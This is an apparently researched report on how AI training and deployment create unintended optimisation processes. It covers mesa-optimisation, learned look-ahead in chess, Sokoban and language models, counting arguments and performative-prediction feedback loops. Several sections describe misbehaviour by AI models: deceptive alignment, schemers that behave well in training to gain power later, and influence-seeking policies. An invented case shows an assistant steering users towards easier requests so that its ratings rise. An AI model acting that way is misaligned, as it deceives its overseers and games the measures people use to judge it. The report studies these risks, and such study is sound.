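# New and Dangerous Optimisation Processes Created by AI Systems

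## What an optimisation process is and when AI creates a new one

An optimisation process moves a system towards a small set of outcomes from many starting points, and returns to its course when something disturbs it. Natural selection is one example, and a thermostat holding a room at 20 degrees is a much simpler one. The outcomes a process moves towards are its target, whether or not anybody chose them.

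AI developers run optimisation processes on purpose. Training a model means adjusting the numbers inside it, in many small steps, so that its outputs score better on some measure. Training or deploying AI may also create further processes as a by-product, with targets that no person, firm or market was pursuing. A trained model might search for plans that serve an objective its developers never chose. A recommender system and its users might push one another towards tastes that neither the users nor the company wanted. Groups of AI agents (AI systems that take actions over many steps, usually through software tools) might settle on a common course that nobody gave them. Some variants of a system might spread because people or programs copy them more often. The evidence for these processes varies widely, and several resemble things that markets, bureaucracies and rumours did long before computers.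 Telling them apart requires a usable definition of optimisation, and the existing definitions are less precise than the word suggests.

### Targets, basins and recovery

In 2020, the researcher Alex Flint proposed defining an optimising system only by its behaviour. Such a system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from any point in a larger set of starting configurations, called the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so even if disturbed on the way.

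One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess, *x*, and measures the error as (*x*² − 2)², which is zero when the guess is right. At each step it calculates the slope of the error, 4*x*(*x*² − 2), and moves the guess slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This method, gradient descent, also trains most AI models. With a step size of 0.05, for example, a first guess of 1 becomes 1.2, then 1.33, then 1.39, and soon settles at 1.414. If someone changes the guess to 1.6 while the program runs, the next step brings it back to 1.42. But a first guess of 5 overshoots to −18, and later guesses move further and further from the answer, because 5 lies outside the basin.

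A tree grows towards its full size whether it starts as a seed, a sapling or a half-grown trunk, and it can sprout a new trunk if someone cuts it at the base. But we cannot single out a part of the tree that does the optimising. Its DNA is in every cell and does nothing without the cell's machinery. Flint contrasts the tree with a robot that moves a vase, where the robot does the optimising and a tiny change to its memory can stop it or make it move the vase somewhere else. This matters for processes that AI creates, because one built like the tree may have no obvious place to intervene, unlike one built like the robot.

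The main objection to the definition is that not every optimiser is iterative. A program can minimise some functions by solving for the point where the derivative equals zero. It finds the best answer in one calculation, with no intermediate guess to disturb, and most people would still call it an optimiser. Flint's defenders can answer that the computer still passes through a series of physical states on its way to the answer. That gives the process a path, but hardly shows that it can recover from disturbance, since interfering with the calculation halfway usually just spoils it. The objection is weaker for processes that unfold over months of retraining or copying, because there is plenty of time to disturb them and see whether they recover.

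A more serious difficulty is that the result can depend on which system and target someone chooses when applying the definition. Flint says that a satellite in orbit is not an optimising system, because a satellite that gets a push simply stays in its new orbit. But if the target is "wreckage on the ground", the same satellite would count as one if it were in a low orbit, because air drag would bring it down from almost any starting orbit.

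### Optimisation in bits

Flint treats optimisation as a matter of degree, and grades it by robustness: how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, and how large. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley optimises weakly, because a barrier on the slope will stop it. Add a robot that lifts the ball over barriers and the system optimises more strongly. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, had earlier proposed a measure that looks instead at how improbable the outcome is. Rank all the possible outcomes from worst to best by the preferences in question. Find the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one that came about. Then take the base-two logarithm of one over that share:

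bits = log₂(1 / share of outcomes at least this good)

If a process reaches the best of 1,000 equally likely outcomes, the share of outcomes at least that good is 1/1,000, and the result is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Reaching the best of a million gives about 20 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), an essay that compares several such measures, gives a smaller example in which reaching the second best of eight outcomes counts as 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least that good. When outcomes are not equally likely, the share is replaced by the probability of doing at least this well without any optimisation.

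The measure takes both the ranking and the baseline as inputs, and the choice of baseline can largely determine the result. Suppose the readers of a news app all end up on a single topic. If the baseline is a random draw from 1,000 topics, that is about 10 bits of optimisation for each reader. If half of them would have read about it anyway, the figure is 1 bit. Ranks also don't show how far apart outcomes are. The second-best of three outcomes counts the same whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to fix this by using numerical values instead of ranks, but finds that one natural way of doing so has a flaw. Adding a terrible outcome to the list, even one with zero probability, can make the score for everything else arbitrarily low.

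An observer can also make any result look optimised by choosing the target afterwards. Any string of thirty coin flips is a perfect hit if some hidden mind wanted that exact string. Yudkowsky's answer is to treat the target as a hypothesis. The observer uses some of the evidence to guess the target, and the guess must then predict the rest of the evidence better than a description with no optimiser in it. His rule of thumb, which is probably more useful in practice than the formula, is that describing a process as optimisation is useful when observers cannot predict the intermediate steps but can predict a narrow outcome. A coin that always lands heads does not qualify, because "it always lands heads" already describes its behaviour completely.

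No formal definition of optimisation is generally accepted. The Dovetail research group's wiki page *Defining optimization* says so and lists problem cases, including a target chosen after the fact and a bottle cap, which confines water to a small space but would not normally be called an optimiser. Measures of goal-directedness, which try to quantify how far a system behaves as if it had a goal, have the same problems. That leaves an informal version of Flint's idea, which is good enough to guide an investigation but too loose to settle a disagreement with someone who draws the system's boundaries differently.

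### Selection and control

*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) divides optimisers into two clusters, which can reach the same target in quite different ways. A selection process tries out candidates. Simulated annealing, a standard search algorithm, builds a possible answer, gets a score for it, builds another, and returns a single choice after many rounds. Trying a poor candidate only uses computing time. A control process has only one attempt, and it acts directly on the world. A heat-seeking missile reads its sensors and adjusts its course, and each adjustment changes which later adjustments are possible. A later essay, *Control vs Selection*, gives a matching example of selection, in which a device can teleport its owner to any point in space and back, so that the owner can sample places until one of them contains the target.

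The difference affects measurement. One can compare a search algorithm's final answer with a candidate drawn at random, but for the missile one has to judge where it would have gone otherwise.

Selection and control can each contain the other. A chess program is a controller, because it plays one game in which every move counts, but it picks each move by searching through thousands of possible continuations. Training an AI model is a search over possible settings of the model, and the result may be a controller that then acts in the world. A thermostat is a controller that does no searching. Demski was replying to a definition that counted only systems with an explicit internal search, and objected that it leaves out plants and anything else that steers towards an end without weighing options. Demski also admits to having no precise statement of the distinction between selection and control.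 The best attempt was that only the final result matters in selection, while every step matters in control. Natural selection doesn't fit this, because evolution tries out candidates but does so live, with real animals.

If an investigator looking for unintended optimisation processes inspects a model and finds no search inside it, they have ruled out only one of the two kinds.

### How a target nobody chose comes about

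Deliberate optimisation can miss what its owners wanted because they have to aim it at something measurable. This measurable stand-in is called a proxy. Clicks, for example, are a proxy for a reader's satisfaction. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. Goodhart's law is now the general name for what happens when people optimise a proxy and it stops tracking the goal.

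Part of this is statistical. Suppose the proxy score is the true value plus an error, and the two are independent and follow bell curves of the same width around zero. Among all the candidates that score 4, the average true value is 2, and among those that score 6, it is 3. Selecting harder on the score therefore widens the gap between the score and the true value, even though the proxy is as good as it was before. Optimisation pressure can also destroy the link between the proxy and the true value. Among headlines that journalists write in the ordinary way, the ones that draw clicks may well belong to better articles. But someone who tunes a headline for clicks alone gets them by promising what the article does not contain.

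AI developers face this problem almost everywhere, since they judge their systems by tests, benchmarks and reward models (models they train to imitate human ratings). *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) describes the problem mathematically, using an agent that improves itself towards a target that differs from the true one by a systematic error. Such an agent can score higher and higher on its evaluator's measure without coming to behave as its developers intended, so making it adapt faster does not solve the problem alone.

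Copying can also lead to a target that nobody chose, and it needs no evaluator. In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection, none of which mentions genes or living things. The members of a population must vary, they must pass their variations on to their copies, and the variants must differ in how often they leave copies. For example, a variant that starts as 1 per cent of a population and copies itself 10 per cent faster than the rest in each round will make up half the population after about 48 rounds, because its ratio to the others starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 per round. This cannot happen without inheritance, because a successful member's copies would be no more likely than anyone else's to share what made it successful.

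In the biologist's sense of "selection", the target is whatever raises the rate of copying. Nobody has to rank the variants or want any of them to spread, and the trait that spreads may be useful, useless or harmful to everyone involved. Demski uses "selection" more broadly, to include an engineer's search algorithm, but below the word on its own has the biologist's meaning.

### Misuse, accident and structure

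People who write about AI risk have mostly sorted it by its cause. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) described the prevailing division at the time, between misuse and accident. Misuse covers harm from people who use AI unethically, most clearly with malicious intent, and accident covers harm from systems that behave in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that both categories focus on the last step in the causal chain, so they added structure, which covers the ways a technology changes people's situation and incentives. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Its interlocking timetables required fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, which, on one prominent but contested reading, helped to cause the war even though the trains ran as intended.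 In their AI example, AI makes missile submarines easier to find, and a state that fears losing its nuclear deterrent might strike early in a crisis, even if no AI system takes part in the fighting.

They distinguish structural risks from misuse and accidents by asking whether changing the behaviour of one person, such as a malicious user or a careless engineer, would remove much of the risk. If it would not, it is better to ask what conditions created the risk, as one would ask how a slope became steep enough for an avalanche.

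Later works still use this scheme, under varying names. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, keeps misuse and structural risks but divides accidents into misalignment, where the AI system knowingly goes against its developer's intent, and mistakes, where it does not know that it is causing harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. All three warn that their categories overlap.

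The fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018 shows why. It first looked like a technical accident, a failure of machine vision, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, and that engineers had switched the brake off. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the engineers worried that a jumpy car would compare badly with competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. The crash can be described as both an accident and a structural failure. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an essay co-written by the researcher Jess Whittlestone, concludes that structure is a perspective on any risk rather than a separate category of risk, so it makes no sense to ask what share of the total is structural. The essay likens the idea to Andrew Critch's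 "robust agent-agnostic processes", which continue in the same direction whichever participant is replaced.

The AI researcher David Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, asked people to stop using "accident" and "misuse" as a pair. Krueger argues that "accident" suggests nobody could have foreseen the harm and "misuse" suggests a villain, while the most likely disasters involve people who knowingly take a risk for their own benefit. Several readers replied that they still needed the distinction. They said that an AI system that does what its designers wanted differs from one that does what they never wanted, and that newcomers who hear about AI catastrophe tend to assume the former. Both points seem right, since Krueger's is about who is to blame and the readers' is about how the harm happens.

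Mechanism matters most for processes whose targets nobody pursued, and the usual risk categories are too coarse to capture it. An objective that a model picked up in training is classed as misalignment. A feedback loop between a platform and its users is classed as structural risk, along with an arms race between governments that know what they are doing. A treaty might end the arms race, but it would not affect the feedback loop, at least until somebody noticed that the loop existed.

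### Two questions about novelty

This report uses two questions as a working test of whether AI has created a new optimisation process. The test is a way to sort cases and is not established in the literature.

- Did any person, firm or market already pursue the target?
- If humans did the AI's work, would the process stop, or would it only slow down?

A process is fully new when nobody pursued its target and it would stop without the AI. Often only one of these conditions holds, which usually means that AI has made an old process faster or cheaper.

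Whether a process is dangerous is a separate question from whether it is new. A process is more dangerous when its target is harmful, when it is strong enough to reach a narrow target that would otherwise be very unlikely, when it operates on a large scale, and when it is hard to correct. If every chatbot drifted towards overusing the same adverb, that might be a new process but would do almost no harm, whereas arms races have existed as long as armies and can kill millions.

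Three invented cases show how the test works. In the first, a gang of fraudsters uses a language model, a system that has learned to produce text, to write letters that pretend to come from the victim's bank. The target is other people's money in the gang's account, and the process recovers from disturbance: when a bank's filter blocks one wording, the gang tries another. But the gang wanted the money before it had the model, and if it had to hire human writers it would carry on with fewer letters. The process is therefore an old one, and the case is misuse, which is harm that a person intends and uses AI to bring about. It may still be the most dangerous of the three cases, because the gang could go from sending 500 letters a week to sending 500,000. If the gang also lets software keep and vary the letters that bring in the most money, selection shapes wording that no one wrote, but the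 target is still the gang's.

Suppose two AI developers are each about to release a product. Both would like three months of testing, but each fears that the other will launch first and take the customers, so both cut testing to three weeks. If one of them restores a month and then loses a contract, it cuts again. The pair therefore returns to short testing after a disturbance, although neither company wanted short testing for its own sake. This case fails the question about human work, even though its target looks new, because the same pressure would apply if the products were aircraft or medicines that people designed by hand. The companies are racing to sell AI, but AI doesn't create the pressure to race. If AI systems wrote most of the code, the race would go faster, but the pressure would still come from competition. This is a coordination failure, an outcome that all parties would rather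 avoid but that each one's incentives produce.

The last case is an assistant whose developer retrains it every month on its users' ratings. Suppose users are happy with 95 per cent of its answers to easy requests and 60 per cent of its answers to hard ones. If half the requests are hard, overall satisfaction is 77.5 per cent. Some versions of the assistant may happen to nudge people towards simpler questions, perhaps by offering a quick summary to someone who had begun a difficult analysis. If only a fifth of the requests are then hard, satisfaction rises to 88 per cent, even though the assistant has not improved at either kind of request. A developer who compares versions by their average rating will keep the ones that nudge, and users' requests will become simpler over the months.

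This can happen if the retraining credits whole conversations rather than crediting each answer only with its own rating, or if the developer picks between versions by their average ratings overall. Both directly reward an answer for making the next request easier. Nobody at the company has to know about the nudging, and the assistant does not need to have anything like a plan to nudge.

The developer pursued high ratings, so one could call the process old, much as one can redescribe the satellite. Two tests help show whether anyone pursued this target. The first is to bring in a batch of new users with hard problems. If the mix of requests shifts back towards easy ones as retraining continues, then easy requests are part of what the process moves towards, though nobody at the company asked for that. The second is to tell the developer. If the developer is dismayed and removes the effect,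 they were not pursuing it. If they keep it for the sake of the ratings, they have adopted the target, and from then on the case belongs with ordinary commercial incentives.

It is less clear whether the process would stop if humans did the work. Human advisers whose pay depends on customer ratings also learn to dodge hard cases, but their habits differ from one adviser to the next, and they generally know what they are doing. The uniform monthly shift across all users would stop, because it depends on the company retraining and redeploying a single model. It seems fair to call the process new, though a critic could put more weight on its resemblance to what human advisers do.

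The process has a mildly harmful target, and its strength depends on how heavily the developer relies on ratings. Its scale could be enormous if the assistant has hundreds of millions of users. The developer can correct the problem by stopping the retraining at any time, but may see little reason to, because the number it watches most closely has just gone up by more than ten points.

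## Search that training builds inside a model

Training can also produce a model that plans, unlike the assistant that nudged its users towards easier questions. The model's plans may serve an objective that nobody gave it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) named this mesa-optimisation, from "mesa", which the paper translates from Greek as "below".

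### How training can produce a search

Training searches for model parameters that raise a score, such as the share of games won. The score depends only on what the model does, so a model could score well using memorised answers, rules of thumb, or a procedure that generates several possible actions, predicts where each would lead and picks the best. If such a procedure scores highest and gradient descent can find it, training will tend to produce it, even though no programmer wrote any search code.

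Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimiser and the score it optimises the base objective. A trained model that itself searches through options is a mesa-optimiser, and the standard it uses to rank them is its mesa-objective. The term "mesa-optimiser" describes the algorithm that the whole network runs, not a second agent inside it. It is narrower than Flint's definition of an optimising system because it requires an internal search and an explicitly represented objective, which thermostats and trees lack.

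The paper's main illustration is evolution, which selected human brains for how well they spread genes. Brains can plan, but people mostly plan for food, comfort or company, and some decide not to have children. The paper offers this only as an analogy, and it would be a weak basis for predicting what gradient descent does.

Some tasks give training little reason to build a search. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. Chess has far too many positions for that, and Hubinger and colleagues explain the difference with a small model. Suppose an environment contains *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs its own strategy. Training has *P* bits of optimisation to spend. It spends *f*(*x*) of them on enabling the model to do *x* bits of search whenever it runs, and spreads the rest across the *N* situations as ready-made responses. Each situation then gets this many bits in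 total:

(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

If building each bit of search takes 100 bits of training, then with 10 kinds of situation, adding one bit of search removes 10 bits of ready-made response from each, a net loss. With 1,000 kinds, it removes only a tenth of a bit from each, a net gain. This calculation assumes that no two situations share a strategy, and that search takes the same amount of training to build however varied the environment is. Neither assumption holds for real tasks, but it still seems plausible that more varied environments favour search.

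A search is also a compact way to store behaviour. A list of every turn in one very long maze may take up more space than a general routine for solving mazes, so a training process that favours simple models might produce the routine from a single maze. Large networks have more room for a search, and a memory that lasts from one step to the next lets them run it for longer. Training a model to predict people might also encourage search, because people plan and the model could reuse the machinery that predicts their planning. Narrow tasks, penalties on computing time and hand-written search code all make learned search less likely.

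Gradient descent may fail to build even a very useful search, because it moves by small improvements and so needs the half-built versions to be of some use too. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a mathematical case in which gradient descent succeeds. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, processes its input in layers. One with *k* layers can carry out depth-first search, which follows a branch to its end before backing up to try another, while looking 1 + 2^(*k*−3) steps ahead (9 steps with six layers and 129 with ten). The proof covers training on worked examples chosen for the purpose, so it does not establish how often ordinary training data would produce the same result.

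### Two objectives that agree in training

Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to find doors in training mazes where every door is red. An agent that searches for routes to doors and one that searches for routes to red things both get perfect scores, so gradient descent has no difference in score to work from.

In a building with blue doors and a red bucket in one corner, the door-seeker still finds a door, but the red-seeker plans an efficient route to the bucket. It has kept its planning skill and applies it to the wrong target. If someone moves the bucket, the red-seeker plans a new route, as an optimisation process should, whereas an agent that had only memorised turns would get lost.

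The developer could add 100 training mazes with blue doors and red buckets. The red-seeker would then solve at most 10,000 of the 10,100 mazes, so training would tend to favour the door-seeker. But the developer would first have to realise that colour could matter, and the agent might instead have learned to look for handles or for gaps in the outer wall.

In symbols, the relationship is:

θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

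Here θ is the model's settings, π is a policy (a rule that picks an action in each situation) and E is an average. Training picks the settings whose policy does best on the base objective, and the model picks the policy that does best on the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is not in the first half of the formula, so training can correct it only where it leads to worse behaviour.

There is reason to expect models to learn proxies, and not just goals based on accidental features such as colour, because a proxy saves the model work. A child who cared only about spreading genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces the chance of having children twenty years later. Disliking pain is much simpler. A cleaning robot might learn to maximise the dust in its vacuum cleaner, which works well on dusty floors, but if it comes across a potted plant, it can collect more by vacuuming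 up the soil. Goodhart's law then applies to the proxy inside the model as well as to the developer's score.

A mistaken belief can also hide the mismatch. Hubinger and colleagues describe a robot whose objective is to minimise the amount of stuff in existence. It cleans diligently because it wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt, so it would become worse at its job if it understood physics better.

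### Policies that seek influence

AI researcher Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* extends the argument to models that understand a good deal about the world. Training tries out a vast number of policies and refines those that score well. Some policies might aim to gain influence, and a sophisticated enough one would also score well, because doing well in training is a good way for a model to gain influence later. The score alone can't distinguish such a policy from one that pursues the intended goal.

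Christiano doesn't claim to know how often training would find such policies. He worries because influence is useful for many different goals, while the intended goal is a narrow target. Training changes policies gradually, which he finds reassuring because a model may already be doing roughly the right thing before it is capable enough to benefit from seeking influence. But if the model still understands the goal imperfectly by then, a small step towards seeking influence could raise the score as much as a small step towards understanding the goal better. Christiano compares the result to economies and ecosystems, which also produce "greedy" patterns that expand their own influence.

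Hubinger and colleagues use the term deceptive alignment for a related case, in which a model behaves as if it had the base objective because doing so serves its own objective. Both arguments require a model that represents its own training and has aims that extend beyond that training, which is much more than a maze agent needs.

### Planning inside networks

The case for worrying about mesa-optimisation combines three claims: that a model searches, that it has a stable objective of its own, and that this objective is harmful. Most of the laboratory evidence is about the first claim.

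Researchers look for search in a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from these activations, such as the move after next. But probes can pick up information that the network never uses, so changing the activations and seeing how the network's behaviour changes is a stronger test.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. They set aside the engine's hand-written tree search and studied only its network, which picks a move in a single pass. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that altered the strong network's choice but hardly affected the weak one's. Then they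 copied the strong network's activations for one square from a run on the altered board into a run on the original.

The square that mattered was where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply. Overwriting it in the tenth layer reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a 50 per cent probability into 13 per cent. Overwriting the most influential square with no obvious role in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to turn 50 per cent into about 37. A single number controlled how much information passed from the second move's square back to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting that number to zero had almost as large an effect as overwriting the second move's square.

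Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that were likely to need look-ahead, and they do not claim that the network uses it in every position. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found signs of look-ahead up to seven moves deep and along several lines of play at once, but the results varied widely between positions. Look-ahead also doesn't always decide the network's move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", and attributes this to learned priors (roughly, habits about which moves are usually good) that override the look-ahead.

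More direct evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get one stuck for good. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of how the game works. Probes could predict from the agent's activations which way it would later push a box off each square. Together, these predictions formed routes, which grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets and changed when one turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the routes became more accurate.

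The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one, and changed the agent's activations to mark the short route as unused and point towards the long one. The agent walked the long way in 90 to 99 per cent of levels, depending on which layer they changed. In levels that tested where it would push a box, it chose the long route in 56 to 81 per cent. Random changes of similar size worked in about 28 to 34 per cent of the walking levels and 4 to 32 per cent of the box levels. An agent that ran on fixed reflexes would be unlikely to carry out an edited plan.

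In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that a similar network formed a plan that affected its behaviour and predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. Training had also encouraged the network to pace in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute. Some of the same researchers later traced part of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). They report that connections between stored moves encode how each action changes a position. These connections extend routes from both ends, and obstacles suppress the routes.

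### Planned rhymes

Language models have a much less obvious need to plan, since they produce one word, or piece of a word, at a time. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, planned a rhyme in advance, although Anthropic's researchers had guessed that Claude wrote verse with little forethought. When the model completed a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot, activations that stood for "rabbit" appeared at the line break, before it had written any of the line that ended with that word. When the researchers replaced these activations with ones for another word, the model wrote a different line with a different ending. Making the same change elsewhere in the text had no effect.

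Work published in 2026 on open models, whose internals anyone can examine, is less uniform. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering altered both the rhyme and the words before it in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters (adjustable settings). In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) apply a stricter test to Qwen-3 models. A plan must both cause the later word and shape the words that prepare for it. For example, a model that is about to write "accountant" has to write "an" first. Setting the activations for the planned word to zero made the models worse at choosing "an". Multiplying those activations by five corrected many failures, and the gains were slightly larger in bigger models.

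The results for couplets were weaker. Steering the larger Qwen-3 models to a new rhyme worked about 40 per cent of the time, compared with a success rate of around 60 per cent without steering. The words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did, so the models had a target rhyme but did little to build the line towards it.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) also found that a model can contain information it doesn't use. In Gemma-3-27B, swapping the activations at the line break moved the output to another rhyme in 63 per cent of samples. The confidence interval is wide, from 48 to 78 per cent, because the experiment used only five pairs of prompts. In the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models tested, the effect was close to zero, although probes could read the rhyme at the line break. Those models kept drawing on the last word of the first line instead, and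 they could be steered from that word. Part of the disagreement between the 2026 results is therefore about where a plan has to be stored to count as a plan.

None of this shows what the largest commercial models do. Hanna and Ameisen point out that ordinary language training supplies the correct next word even after the model has made a mistake, which weakens the pressure to plan. But developers now use a great deal of reinforcement learning on the model's own output, which makes the model continue from its mistakes. Many current models also write out their reasoning, and a model that drafts several plans and picks the best is searching in plain text, whether or not it also searches in its activations.

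### Search without a separate objective

The chess and Sokoban networks learned to search, or to do something close to it, although nobody programmed them to. The chess network plans to win, and the Sokoban agent plans to get boxes onto targets, as their developers intended. When a language model plans a rhyme, the plan covers only one line. These experiments did not find a stable objective that differed from the training score, let alone a harmful one.

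The nearest evidence comes from a video game in which an agent learned to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It had learned something other than what its developers rewarded, and pursued it competently. But we can't tell from this behaviour whether the agent searches or only has a strong habit of running right. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective.

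A model that did plan towards an objective of its own would be a strong candidate for a new optimisation process, because nobody would otherwise have pursued that objective and the search would stop without the model. Training would also have created the objective. Critics could see a similar risk in a firm that promotes ambitious managers on past results, but those managers bring their ambitions with them.

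### Heuristics and counting arguments

Sceptics often describe neural networks as bundles of heuristics, many shallow shortcuts that together produce good behaviour. A chess network, for example, could learn that a certain knight move is good just from the shape of the position. If a model is only a collection of such shortcuts, it has no single objective that could be wrong, and in an unfamiliar setting it should make scattered errors instead of competently pursuing the wrong goal.

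That description fits the language models fairly well. Hanna and Ameisen call their planning abilities "piecemeal", with separate mechanisms for grammar and for rhyme. It fits the Sokoban agent badly, and chess seems to involve both habits and look-ahead. A system can steer without search, since a control process can move towards a target without comparing options. But a bundle of heuristics probably can't invent an effective plan for a situation unlike anything in its training.

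The other dispute is about how likely a model's objective is to be wrong, if it has one. Hubinger and colleagues argue that when training data cannot distinguish between many objectives, most of the models that score well will have a wrong one, because wrong objectives outnumber right ones. A later report by the researcher Joe Carlsmith discusses a similar argument about schemers, AI systems that behave well in training to gain power afterwards. According to this argument, many goals could motivate a schemer, but only a few would make a model behave well for the intended reasons.

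*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a 2024 essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, replies that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot learn. If a yes-or-no task has 1,024 possible inputs and a network is trained on 1,000 of them, there are 2²⁴ (nearly 17 million) ways to answer the remaining 24, and only one is entirely right. Yet networks regularly do well on examples they have not seen. Counting the candidates gives a probability only if training is equally likely to produce each one, which is not the case. Belrose and Pope also reject the idea that a network has a separate place for a goal, which training fills with one goal from a list.

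Carlsmith's report had already separated a strict version of the argument, which depends on something like equal chances, from a "hazy" one. In the hazy version, there seem to be many ways for a schemer to score well, so scheming deserves real weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. Critics respond that one could argue just as hazily that networks will fail on new examples. Some defenders answer that networks generalise only because researchers spent years finding methods that work, and that nobody has yet done the same to prevent scheming. This is partly right, but neural networks tend towards simple solutions even without special measures to encourage them.

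Hubinger and colleagues also make an argument that does not assume all objectives are equally likely. If training favours simple models, and wrong objectives greatly outnumber right ones, then the simplest objective that scores well is likely to be a wrong one. For example, "reach something red" may well be easier to represent than "reach a door". Belrose and Pope's main objection does not defeat this argument, but the argument depends on what is simple for a network, which nobody can measure well. It also gives more reason to expect crude proxies than scheming, because scheming requires a model to represent its own training.

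Belrose and Pope therefore seem right that counting possible goals can't give a probability of disaster. But they don't show that training will find the intended goal when the data also fit other goals. Experiments can show how much variety the data need, and the coin game gave an encouraging result. Placing the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels made the failure much rarer.

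## Loops between a deployed system and the people it serves

Varied training data help while the developer controls where the data come from, but a system in public use gets much of its new data from people who have already read its recommendations, paid the interest rates it set or acted on its advice. If its outputs change those people, the next version learns from the changed people. Over many rounds, the system and its users can drift towards a state that nobody chose, even if the system does no search or planning.

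### Predictions that change what they predict

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues described this kind of loop mathematically. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that thinks an applicant may default will charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts change which roads drivers take, and crime forecasts change where police patrol.

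Companies usually respond to shifting data by retraining the model. Perdomo and colleagues write the rule like this:

θₜ₊₁ = argmin_θ E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θₜ)

Here θₜ is the model in round *t*, D(θₜ) is the population once people have reacted to that model, Z is one person's data, and ℓ is the loss, a measure of the model's error. The company releases a model, waits for people to react, fits the new model that does best on the resulting data, and repeats.

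Suppose a model predicts a single number, and the outcome equals 10 plus half the last prediction. If the model starts by predicting 0, the outcome is 10. The retrained model predicts 10, which makes the outcome 15, and the next predictions are 15, 17.5 and 18.75, approaching 20. At 20 the prediction is right, and retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable. If someone resets the prediction to 30, the next two are 25 and 22.5, so the loop moves back towards 20, as an optimisation process should, although nobody chose 20 as a target.

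If the factor is 1.2 instead of one half, the predictions run 0, 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 and keep growing. A stable point still exists at −50, but the predictions' distance from it grows by a fifth in every round.

The general result depends on three quantities. The sensitivity, ε, is how far the population moves when the model changes by one unit. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change, and γ is the loss's minimum curvature. Each retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most εβ/γ, so the models converge if ε is less than γ/β. For squared error, β and γ are both 2, so the threshold is 1, which lies between the two factors in the example.

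Above the threshold, retraining can fail to settle, and some loops have no stable point. If the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than a half, and 0 otherwise, the retrained model alternates between predicting 1 and predicting 0 for ever. Perdomo and colleagues simulated credit scoring with data on 18,357 people, in which applicants could alter three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look like safer borrowers. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the features were hard to alter, and diverged when they were easy to alter.

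*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, reports that later work has extended these results to neural networks. It also describes methods that slow retraining to prevent large jumps, and the risk that some stabilising methods introduce bias by favouring models whose data vary less.

### Following a change and gaining from it

Retraining by this rule treats each round's population as given. The bank's new model is not rewarded for defaults that the old one caused, so the loop only adapts to the changes it causes. A training process that scored each model on its predictions after the model had affected people would favour models that make people easier to predict.

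Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic applies to readers of a news site. Suppose 70 per cent of a group of readers would click on a political story if the site predicted a 50 per cent chance of a click. The site shows the story more prominently when its prediction is higher, and each ten-point increase in the prediction raises the true click rate by two points. If the prediction starts at 50 per cent, repeated retraining moves it to 70, 74 and 74.8 per cent, and it settles at 75, where it matches the true click rate.

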